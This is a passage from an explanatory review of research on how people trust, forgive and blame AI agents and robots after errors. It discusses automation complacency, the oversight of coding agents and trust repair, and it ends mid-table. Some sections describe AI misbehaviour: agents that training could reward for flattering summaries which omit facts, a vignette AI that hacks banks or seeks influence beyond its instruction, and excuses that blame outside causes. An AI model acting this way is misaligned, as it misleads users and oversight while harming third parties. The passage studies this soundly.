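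The result does not really conflict with the findings about people, because participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. Those who saw the error first had 13 correct classifications in which to regain confidence, while those who saw it last had none. One participant whose AI got the first image wrong described it as going "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". A late failure may well reduce trust more at the time but have a smaller lasting effect.

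Trust in a machine can partly recover after an error. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, a drone's wrong advice cut civilians' average trust from 4.45 to 2.73, but trust later rose to 3.29, regaining about a third of the loss. To find out whether a long good record protects trust in an AI as it protects trust in a person, experimenters would need to vary the length of the record before the error and give every group the same number of correct answers after it.

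### Learning which errors to expect

People can tolerate predictable errors more easily than unpredictable ones because predictable errors take less checking to catch. Suppose an agent gets five messages in every hundred wrong, and four of those errors occur among the 20 messages for which it has to choose between similar files. A student who knows this can catch four of the five errors by checking only those 20 messages. A student who doesn't know it would have to check about 80 messages, chosen at random, to catch as many. Knowing the pattern gives the first student good reason to be more tolerant, although the agent is no more accurate.

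Users of coding agents may learn in this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's agent Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users (a turn is the agent's work between one instruction and its next stop).

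Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action in advance, which means they rarely need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Fewer interventions can also accompany better results. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

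The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence that users are watching closely than it seems. With automatic approval on, users can no longer refuse an action before the agent takes it, so interrupting becomes the main way to stop it. Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching errors. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone.

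The rise in automatic approval has other possible causes. Because the default is manual approval, some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken time to find the setting. Self-selection is a more serious problem. People who lose patience with the agent's early errors never reach 750 sessions, so the average could rise even if no individual became more trusting. The same problem affects any comparison between people who have ridden in self-driving cars and people who haven't, since people who already trust the cars are more likely to book a ride.

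A better test would follow the same users before and after the agent made a serious error. If experience makes people more tolerant, experienced users should be less likely than new ones to turn off automatic approval afterwards.

### When checking becomes a formality

The main objection to relying on experience is that it can lead to automation complacency, which means checking a system less than its remaining risk justifies because it has usually worked. Some reduction in checking is sensible, since checking takes time and finds little when errors are rare.

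Research by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues is the usual evidence that relying on automation can make people less vigilant. They found that people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people with no aid, as Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) recount in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*. People with the aid made omission errors, missing events that it failed to report, and commission errors, following it when it was wrong. Because the research compared people with and without an aid, it does not establish that vigilance keeps falling as people get to know a system. But it does suggest that apparent tolerance may be a failure to notice errors, since someone who misses a failure will keep using the system just as calmly as someone who has noticed it and decided to accept it.

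Approval rates are ambiguous for the same reason. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives a 93 per cent approval rate for agents' permission requests. Users could have reached that rate by supervising well, if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless and they refused the rest, or by approving harmful requests as readily as harmless ones.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. An agent takes over work its user once did, so the user gets less practice and knows less about the details. Repeated approval requests also tire the user, who stops reading them closely. When a rare failure occurs, the user may have neither the attention nor the skill to catch it. The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation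 in 1983, that operators become less prepared to take over as a system becomes more capable.

Expertise does not fully protect people from relying too much on an agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts may also rely too much on an agent when they work slightly outside their own field, such as in a new programming language. AI developers could make the problem worse if they train agents on users' approvals. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training could reward agents for such summaries even when they leave out something the user needed to know.

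Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. Much of their evidence comes from users' accounts of their own attention and from other kinds of work, such as essay writing with a chatbot. Qadir and Mumtaz cite more direct evidence from a Wharton study, in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice but 17 per cent worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. Those students were still learning, so the result is better evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill than that it makes experts lose one.

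People may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues question this comparison because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That makes agents harder to supervise, but people may still learn to do it, and are more likely to if they find out about the errors they missed. Participants in the experiment on belief updating saw the correct answer after every question, but a student may never hear that an agent left an important point out of an email.

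### Telling tolerance from inattention

People can only tolerate an error in the full sense if they know about it. Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to check whether overseers are still paying attention, including planting known errors in an agent's work, timing their reviews, and tracking how often they disagree with the agent. The table applies these checks to a user who seems untroubled by an agent's errors.

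| Check | Learned tolerance | Inattention | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Notices them and keeps using the agent | Misses them, but can find them when told to look | Misses them even when told to look |
| Review time | Short for routine work, longer for complex or risky work | Short for everything | May be long |
| Rejected work | Falls only if the agent makes fewer errors | Falls even if the agent does not improve | Falls even if the agent does not improve |

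The number of drafts a user rejects is hard to interpret without a separate count of errors. Suppose a student rejects ten of an agent's first hundred drafts and four of the next hundred. If the number of drafts with errors also fell from ten to four, the student has adjusted well. If it stayed at ten, the student approved at least six drafts with errors. A second person could check a random sample of approved drafts to estimate how many errors the student is missing.

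Planted errors give the clearest evidence because the experimenter knows what the user should have found. The errors need to be harmless, and the experimenter has to remove any that the user misses before the work goes out. Users who expect planted errors may also be more careful than usual, so the results could make them look more careful than they normally are. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance instead of to improve oversight.

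Experimenters can also test whether users catch errors because they know the agent's usual mistakes or because they check carefully in general, by planting some errors that the agent often makes and others that the user has never seen. A student who catches every wrong project name but misses an email addressed to the wrong professor has learned the agent's usual mistakes, and may have stopped looking for others.

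## Does a machine that behaves like a person get more forgiveness?

Human-like behavior can raise trust in a machine, but there is little evidence that it makes people more forgiving when the machine fails. People tolerate small errors from machines they find friendly, and they may react more strongly when a machine breaks a social rule, for example by coming too close. An apology sometimes helps after an error, perhaps more because the user learns something about what went wrong than because the apology sounds human.

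### Feeling familiar at first sight

An email agent that has a first name and a warm voice and often asks how the project is going may feel familiar to a student who has never used it. This social familiarity, the sense of dealing with a known party or a known kind of party, can come from shared history or from human-like cues alone. Unlike months of use, the cues don't help the student learn which errors to expect.

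Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in a 1996 book that people treat computers, television and new media like real people and places. Nass and Youngme Moon later called such responses mindless, meaning that people apply social rules to a computer without believing it is a person. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes how this might lead to trust. People who notice social cues apply the rules of thumb they use with each other, and so may expect the machine to have human abilities. That expectation is doubtful, since a designer can give an agent a voice without changing how it picks out files.

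People sometimes anthropomorphise machines, or attribute human traits to them, even when designers haven't encouraged it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that some owners of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners named them, treated them much like pets and tolerated more odd behaviour from them than from other cleaning robots. It attributes this tolerance to the robots being harmless and useful around the house, so the names may have resulted from the owners' affection rather than caused their patience. The paper also cites Army Research Laboratory work that likens trust in robots to trust in animals. Operators accepted unpredictable behaviour more readily if the robot was friendly or "cute", but also if its errors were mild, the setting was safe and the operators had trained with it. Low stakes and experience, rather than the robot's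 charm, could therefore explain much of the tolerance.

### Human likeness and trust

Natarajan and Gombolay (2020), in *Effects of Anthropomorphism and Accountability on Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, found that people who perceived a robot as more human-like also trusted it more. Causation could run in either direction, because people who already trust a robot may be more likely to see human qualities in it. Experiments that vary the robot's presentation are better evidence of cause. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites one in which people trusted a robot more when its introduction stressed its likeness to humans rather than to machines. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 33 people reported more trust in an automated factory vehicle when a small humanoid robot rode on it as a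 mock driver.

Neither result shows what happens when the machine fails. *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023) comes closer, because its 51 participants worked with an industrial robot that made a mistake. Roesler presented the robot to some of them in human terms and to others in technical terms. General trust did not differ between the two groups, although 51 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The first group did think the robot was more transparent, so the human terms may have made them feel they understood it.

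In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more*, Gall and Stanton (2024) gave artificial teammates different military ranks in an air-traffic control game. Their 31 participants favoured human-like agents of low rank, so people may also be readier to forgive a machine that resembles a junior colleague than one that resembles a commanding officer.

Liking a machine's manner is also different from relying on it. Georgia Tech describes research by Sidney Scott-Sharoni suggesting that people may prefer personable AI but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic. TU Dortmund reports an online experiment in which 261 people used conversational agents that failed and then tried to regain their trust. Human-like responses and explanations of how the system worked restored stated trust about equally well, but people were more likely to keep using the agents that gave explanations.

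### Small slips and broken social rules

A machine can break social rules once people apply them to it. Robotics researchers distinguish performance errors, which spoil the task, from social errors, such as interrupting someone. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites a study in which a moving robot lost more trust by entering people's personal space than by stopping abruptly or taking a corner badly. Fear could explain some of the difference, because a robot that comes too close might hit someone.

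Humanlike behavior does not seem to make up for poor answers. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes an experiment with Pepper, a humanoid robot that sometimes interrupted people, made irrelevant remarks or gave poorly reasoned suggestions. For half the participants, Pepper also made eye contact, gestured and nodded. Its reliability affected participants' trust more than these social behaviors did.

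People may want a different kind of apology when an error also offends them. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared a routine chatbot apology with one that explained the error and one that expressed empathy. They generally preferred the explanation, but they preferred empathy when the chatbot had given a biased answer and had no clear preference when it had made something up. A biased answer can insult users as well as misinform them, which may be why an explanation alone seemed inadequate. However, the participants were choosing between apologies, and the apology people prefer does not necessarily restore more trust.

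People may also forgive a machine that seems human more readily for human mistakes than for strange ones. One participant in Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment could excuse a robot for putting a puzzle piece in the wrong place, because people do that too, but thought it much worse that the robot closed its gripper on empty air and carried on as if it held something, which people rarely do. This was one person's comment, but it fits the idea that people judge a human-like machine by what they would expect of a person. By that standard, an email agent that confuses two similar project names would be easier to forgive than one that writes to the professor about a project that doesn't exist.

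### Apology, explanation, denial and promise

Trust repair is any attempt to restore trust after an error. Researchers have mostly tested four kinds of message, and the table shows how an email agent might use each after asking a professor about the wrong project.

| Message | What the agent might tell the student | What the student could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | It regrets the mistake | That the system has registered an error |
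| Explanation | It confused two files with similar names | Where to check next time |
| Denial | The student had mislabelled the file | That the fault lay elsewhere, if this is true |
| Promise | It will compare file names before sending | What to hold the next message to |

In practice the four overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Two experiments on "apology" may therefore test different messages. In Guo's experiment, trust in a robot teammate returned to its original level after the robot apologised, gave an explanation and made a promise all at once.

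This may be one reason why the findings conflict. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't and one in which it damaged trust. University of Michigan researchers later tried all four messages with 240 people. None of the messages fully restored trust after three mistakes, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023). The researchers worry that people could miss out on the benefits of robots that might have learned from their mistakes. But a robot that has failed three times without improving deserves less trust than it had at the start, so a message that fully restored trust would leave people trusting the robot too much.

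Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than a robot that had made no response. Both results make sense if a promise raises expectations, because trust would then rise at first and later depend on whether the machine had changed.

Denials generally restore less trust than apologies in which the robot accepts the blame, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that they can even be worse than silence. Timing can matter too. In a simulated emergency described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair trust after its error than if it had tried during the error.

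### Should a machine accept the blame?

OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises the results of two experiments that compared apologies from AI and from human experts. Participants estimated weights from images or judged how attractive something was, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave several accurate estimates and then made an obvious error. Depending on the participant, the adviser then gave no apology, a simple apology, or an apology that blamed either its own limitations or an outside cause.

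The weight people placed on advice fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. This agrees with Prahl and Van Swol's finding that people abandon a computer's advice faster than a specialist's, although here an apology did not close the gap. People's stated confidence did not fall significantly further for the AI, so the double standard appeared only in how much weight they gave the advice.

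A simple apology from the AI repaired neither reliance nor confidence. When participants were estimating weights, an AI apology that blamed an outside cause restored more reliance than one that blamed the AI itself. OwnYourAI attributes this to people thinking of an AI's competence as fixed. If so, they would take an AI's admission of weakness as a sign that the error will happen again, but might expect a person to work on the weakness.

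The two messages were more similar than their labels suggest. The "outside" message was that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images, and the "inside" message was that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image. Both warn the user to be careful with unusual images, and a gap in an AI's data is arguably a fault in the AI. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that machines should blame outside causes for their errors. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 people, participants thought agents that openly accepted blame were more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. Those ratings did not measure whether anyone would follow the agents' advice. An outside excuse might restore more reliance while making the agent less likeable, but it would mislead the user whenever the fault was inside the system.

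### Warnings before an error

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* reports two experiments, one with 64 civilians and one with 65 military participants, on whether a warning softens the effect of an error. Participants watched first-person videos of searches through two abandoned buildings, in which a small drone flew ahead and advised them to proceed normally or with care. In one building, the drone also stated how certain it was. Halfway through each search, its advice was wrong. Half the participants then received an apology that expressed regret and gave an explanation, and the rest heard nothing about the error.

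Both the civilian and military groups trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty. Among civilians, trust also fell less after wrong advice if that advice had included a measure of uncertainty, and it recovered more after an apology. Neither effect appeared in the military group. The paper suggests that military culture might explain the difference, but each apology condition had about 30 people, so the study could also have missed an effect in one group by chance.

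The civilian result supports the idea that people lose more trust in a machine when its errors surprise them. The same paper cites an earlier study in which a mishap lowered people's opinion of a robot less if researchers had told them beforehand that the task was difficult for it. A percentage on a screen could give the same warning without a human-like manner, but it would have to be accurate. If a drone gave the same warning about everything, its errors would disappoint people less, but the warnings wouldn't help anyone decide when to be careful.

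### Errors and deliberate choices

People often distinguish between someone who fails them and someone who decides to put them at risk. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they make the same distinction with robots. In a simulated military mission, participants followed a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, that warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants repeatedly rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model.

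The first explanation repaired all three ratings, but the second repaired only the ability rating. This reaction is sensible because a missed threat may be a one-off, whereas a partner that puts speed before safety will probably do so again. Similarly, if an email agent misread a file, the student might reasonably give it another chance. But if it skipped a check because its designers had put speed first, the student would know that it can read files properly and that it will keep skipping the check. As Kox and colleagues point out, a machine's priorities are those of its developers, so a loss of faith in its benevolence is partly a judgement of them.

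Kox and colleagues found no differences between the human and the robot partner. This counts against the idea that people forgive a partner more simply because it is human, at least when both partners appear on a screen and offer the same explanation. In an earlier study they cite, however, people judged a robot more harshly than a human for incompetence, but a human more harshly for a breach of benevolence or integrity. The kind of breach may explain the different results. Kox and colleagues' partner took a risk for the sake of the mission, while other experiments have used robots that behaved selfishly or broke promises to cooperate. If the earlier result holds, making a machine more human-like could lead people to excuse more of its incompetence and less of its apparent selfishness.

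### A robot that notices its own mistakes

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to a robot that appears to know it has failed. Each of their 54 participants worked with a one-armed robot on six tangram puzzles, in which players fit flat shapes into an outline. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and moved on as if it had.

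Every participant saw three responses, one after each failure. In one, the robot carried on in silence. In another, it said something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to make any necessary fixes. In the third, it named the mistake and apologised. If it had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, it also corrected the mistake itself.

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, participants trusted it significantly more after either spoken response than after silence, with no significant difference between the two spoken responses. When the robot had only frozen, its response made no reliable difference to trust, perhaps because many people took the pause for normal processing and saw nothing to apologise for.

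The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the robot showing awareness of its failure, because it always apologised when it did so. But when the robot asked for help, it did almost as well as when it made the correction itself, even though it fixed nothing. Participants' comments suggest this was because the request made it clear what to do. After a silent failure, some did not know whether to step in, and one felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Others resented the request as an attempt to hand them the robot's job.

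The experiment also compared people who saw the same failure three times with people who saw three different failures. The difference in trust between the groups was not statistically significant, although Tabatabaei and colleagues write in their abstract that repeated failures of the same type reduced trust less. Such an effect would be plausible, because predictable errors should be easier to tolerate. Participants rated the robot as less intelligent after a second failure of a new type, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. Only 18 people saw the same failure repeated, so the comparison could only have detected a large effect.

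### What a machine's apology is worth

People who apologise admit fault and usually risk having it held against them or having to make amends, but a chatbot risks nothing. *Beyond bullshit* argues that a chatbot's apology has only the linguistic form of one, because the chatbot echoes what people say in similar situations and is not the kind of moral agent that can apologise. The message can still be useful, since an explanation such as "Two files had similar names" helps a student whether or not the chatbot feels any regret.

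An apology can also be evidence of dependability, but only if a more dependable system is more likely to give one. Suppose a student thinks an agent is equally likely to be good or poor at noticing its own mistakes. A good agent would report 90 of every 100 errors without being asked, and a poor one would report 30. If the agent reports an error unprompted, the probability that it is good rises to 75 per cent (90 out of 120). If the student finds the error first, the probability falls to 12.5 per cent (10 out of 80), because a good agent would probably have reported it. If the agent then apologises, the probability stays at 12.5 per cent, because both kinds of agent apologise when users complain.

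The robot in the tangram experiment spoke up without waiting for a complaint, which gave participants some reason to trust it more than the silent robot, although both had failed in the same way. Much of the trust that an emotional display wins back lacks that justification. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks or counted the bricks left in a store. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44 per cent of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in their ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, but their ratings of its competence also partly recovered, even though a sad face is no evidence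 that a robot will count bricks correctly next time.

Believing that a machine is conscious seems to strengthen these effects. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, apologies and denials both worked better on people who thought the robot had more conscious experience, even though denials express no remorse. People who see a robot as conscious may simply give more weight to whatever it tells them about its errors. A designer could exploit this by making an unreliable system seem more sentient, and users would be slower to notice that they should stop relying on it.

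An offer of repair is harder to fake because the user can see whether the repair happens. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. Correcting a puzzle is safe, but an email agent that sent the professor a second message without asking could make matters worse.

Some harms need compensation that the machine cannot provide. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, a robot called Robovie wrongly denied 40 students a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held the robot morally accountable to some degree, although it had no money to compensate them.

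## Whom do people blame when an automated system errs?

People usually put most of the blame on whoever made the mistake, whether person or machine. When both make mistakes, the person often gets more of the blame, even if they had little chance of preventing the harm. But people tend to blame an AI more than its user if the AI chose a harmful action by itself. People can also blame a person more than a machine and still prefer to depend on the person.

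Blame is an observer's judgement that a party is at fault for a harm, whether or not the law holds that party liable. Several parties can share it. Suppose a student's email agent asks a professor about the wrong project. The student is the user, the company that built the agent is the maker, and the university is the deployer if it provides the agent to its students. Some systems also have an operator, such as the safety driver in a test car, who watches the machine and steps in when necessary. Some people blame the machine itself. A student who runs an open-source agent on their own computer is user, operator and deployer at once, so the only others to blame are the maker and the machine.

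### Causation, control, foresight and intention

The Path Model of Blame, developed by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, describes how people reach these judgements. People consider whether a party caused the harm and whether it meant to. They weigh its reasons if the harm was intentional, and otherwise consider whether it had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so. Being able to prevent harm depends on control, the power to stop or change what happens, and on foresight, the ability to expect the harm.

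The student helped cause the mistaken email by setting the agent to work, and had some duty to check the result. Whether the student could have prevented the mistake depends partly on whether the agent showed a draft before sending it. The company never saw the email, but may have known that its agent confuses similar files.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested the model with 199 Americans who acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. They compared pairs of parties that a participant thought had both caused the harm by accident. When one party had more of the duty and ability to prevent the harm, it received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. When the two parties matched in both duty and ability, their shares were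 within ten percentage points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs. The model is therefore better at predicting who gets more blame than how much each party gets.

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to people and machines in the same scenarios and concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcomes. If they are right, good intentions would do more to excuse a student who emailed the wrong question than an agent that did the same.

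People can be biased towards blaming a machine over a human for the same accident, but this bias can reverse if the human could have foreseen the accident. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants judged road accidents that differed only in whether a human or an autonomous system was driving. In five of six scenarios, they blamed the autonomous vehicle more and trusted it less. In the sixth, the result reversed sharply, and a follow-up experiment traced this to how far the human driver could have foreseen the incident.

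### When a person and a car share the driving

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) reports five vignette experiments, most of them about cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the second monitors the first and steps in to correct mistakes. Either driver can be a human or a machine. People who use Tesla's Autopilot act as the human monitor.

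In one kind of crash, the main driver is correctly staying on course when the monitor swerves and kills a pedestrian, so only the monitor makes a mistake. In the other, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the monitor does nothing, so both make a mistake. The table shows how 786 people in the first experiment rated each driver from 0 to 100. Each figure is the average of their ratings of blame and causal responsibility. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

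| Main driver | Monitor | Only the monitor errs: main driver | Only the monitor errs: monitor | Both err: main driver | Both err: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Human | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

Participants blamed human and machine monitors almost equally when only the monitor erred. When a human and a machine both erred, participants rated the human's blame 16 to 24 points higher. Most of this gap arose because they blamed the machine less when it was paired with a human than when it was paired with another machine.

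The gap shrank in later experiments, to about 11 points when 375 people read realistic newspaper reports of the crashes, and to less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient towards carmakers, and suggest that federal law should set safety standards instead. A difference of 3 points in 100 is weak support for that conclusion, although people blamed the human more in most demographic groups.

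In the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Liu and Du, 2021), participants read about crashes of semi-autonomous cars. They assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer when the automation had caused the crash than to the driver when the driver had caused it. They also thought victims of automation-caused crashes deserved more compensation, and they judged those crashes more severe whether someone had died or been injured.

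Liu and Du compared crashes with a single culprit, whereas Awad and colleagues' best-known finding concerns crashes with two. This does not fully explain their conflicting results, because Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference between humans and machines even when only one of them erred. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about crashes in which a car's only driver made a mistake. They blamed machines more than humans, a result closer to Liu and Du's. Differences between the scenarios may explain the remaining conflict. Some may be more upsetting than others, and Liu and Du suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative emotions, which increase blame. Some may also make the danger easier for a human to foresee.

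Blame also depends on the machine's role. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 988 UK adults about AI in driving and air traffic control. Depending on the participant, the AI was a tool that supplied information, a trainee that acted under human supervision, or a manager in full control. Participants blamed the AI more than the human when the AI was a tool or a manager, but blamed the human more when the AI was a trainee. This suggests that supervisors attract blame because their job is to catch the machine's mistakes. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

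In the first experiment by Awad and colleagues, the gap in blame between human and machine was largest when the human was driving and the machine was monitoring, so supervision cannot fully explain the gap. People may think of the human as in charge of the car, whether the human or the machine is steering.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the operator's expense.

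One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

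Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated it described systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Managers had known about the blocked pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners to save time and money.

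Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the blame was out of proportion to their control, because the plant's designers and managers had left them with misleading information. In the Path Model's terms, the operators helped cause the damage but had little ability to foresee it. Resilience engineers similarly complain that organisations use "human error" to close an investigation.

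In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people read about a car that had driven itself for a long time before suddenly asking its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. In different versions of the story, the driver had been paying full attention, had chosen to use the entertainment system, or had let their mind wander.

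Participants blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive drivers on a scale from 0 to 100, although they recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. They did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer when the driver was less able to act. Overall, they rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points above the car's and 56 points above the manufacturer's.

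Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because people are bad at staying alert while a machine does the work. Participants seem to have given more weight to the driver's duty to take over than to whether the driver was able to. They might justify blaming drivers who look for a podcast on the grounds that these drivers made themselves unable to react, as drunk drivers do. But this justification is weaker for drivers whose minds wandered, whom participants blamed about as much, and it does not explain why participants held even the attentive driver mainly responsible.

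*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found in four studies that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistake if a manual mode exists, even when the person has no time or ability to use it. People still wanted a manual mode, even when the AI was more efficient and the extra mode cost more. An email agent that lets users inspect every action might similarly expose them to more blame, even if it works too fast for anyone to follow.

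People also place some blame on passengers. In the second experiment by Awad and colleagues, participants gave the human in a fully automated car about 30 out of 100 points of blame for a crash, although that person had no part in the driving. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites evidence that people hold such passengers responsible partly because they expect the passengers to have foreseen possible harm.

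### When an AI agent chooses the method

An AI agent can cause harm in ways that a car's driving system can't, because it may find its own way to carry out a vague instruction. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five vignette experiments in which someone loses money after an AI or a human hacks into bank accounts. In some versions, a user deliberately tells the AI to hack (misuse). In others, the AI does something its user never intended (misalignment), such as choosing to hack when asked only to make money.

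Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table shows average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking | Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Make money by hacking | AI | Human | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | Human | AI | 50 | 74 |
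| Make money | AI | Human | 26 | 94 |

People blamed the user more than the AI for misuse, but blamed the AI more when it had chosen the method. They still blamed a human more than an AI for the same act, whether giving the instruction or carrying it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse than a human.

In another version, the AI chose both the goal and the method, deciding to gather money to gain influence. Blame hardly changed from when it chose only the method. The user's blame score was still 49, even though the user had asked for neither the goal nor the method. Participants' explanations also complicate Hidalgo's contrast. About a quarter of those in the first experiment referred to intention or foresight, so at least some people judge an AI by what it seems to be trying to do.

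A fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company knew from testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway. In the other, it skipped the tests. People judged the company about equally harshly in both versions. Including the company reduced blame for the user but hardly affected blame for the AI.

The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. This lowered the average blame given to a user who had asked only for money from 50 to 28, although the user had done exactly the same thing. People therefore do not divide a fixed amount of blame consistently, and the number of parties in a description can change how they divide it.

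### What happens to the machine's share

It isn't always clear what people mean when they blame a machine. Awad and colleagues' participants gave similar ratings to a car and to the company that made it, so some may have meant the company when they rated the car. The students who held the robot Robovie morally accountable for denying them a prize seem to have meant the robot itself, since they had just dealt with it in person.

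Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. The cases included a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. They blamed it more often in the leak and deletion cases, in which the deployer had contributed to the harm. Participants who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

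A court cannot make an AI pay, so participants then had to divide the fault again among the others. Three participants had each originally given 10 per cent of the fault to the victim of the leaked manuscript, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, but they divided the AI's share in different ways.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
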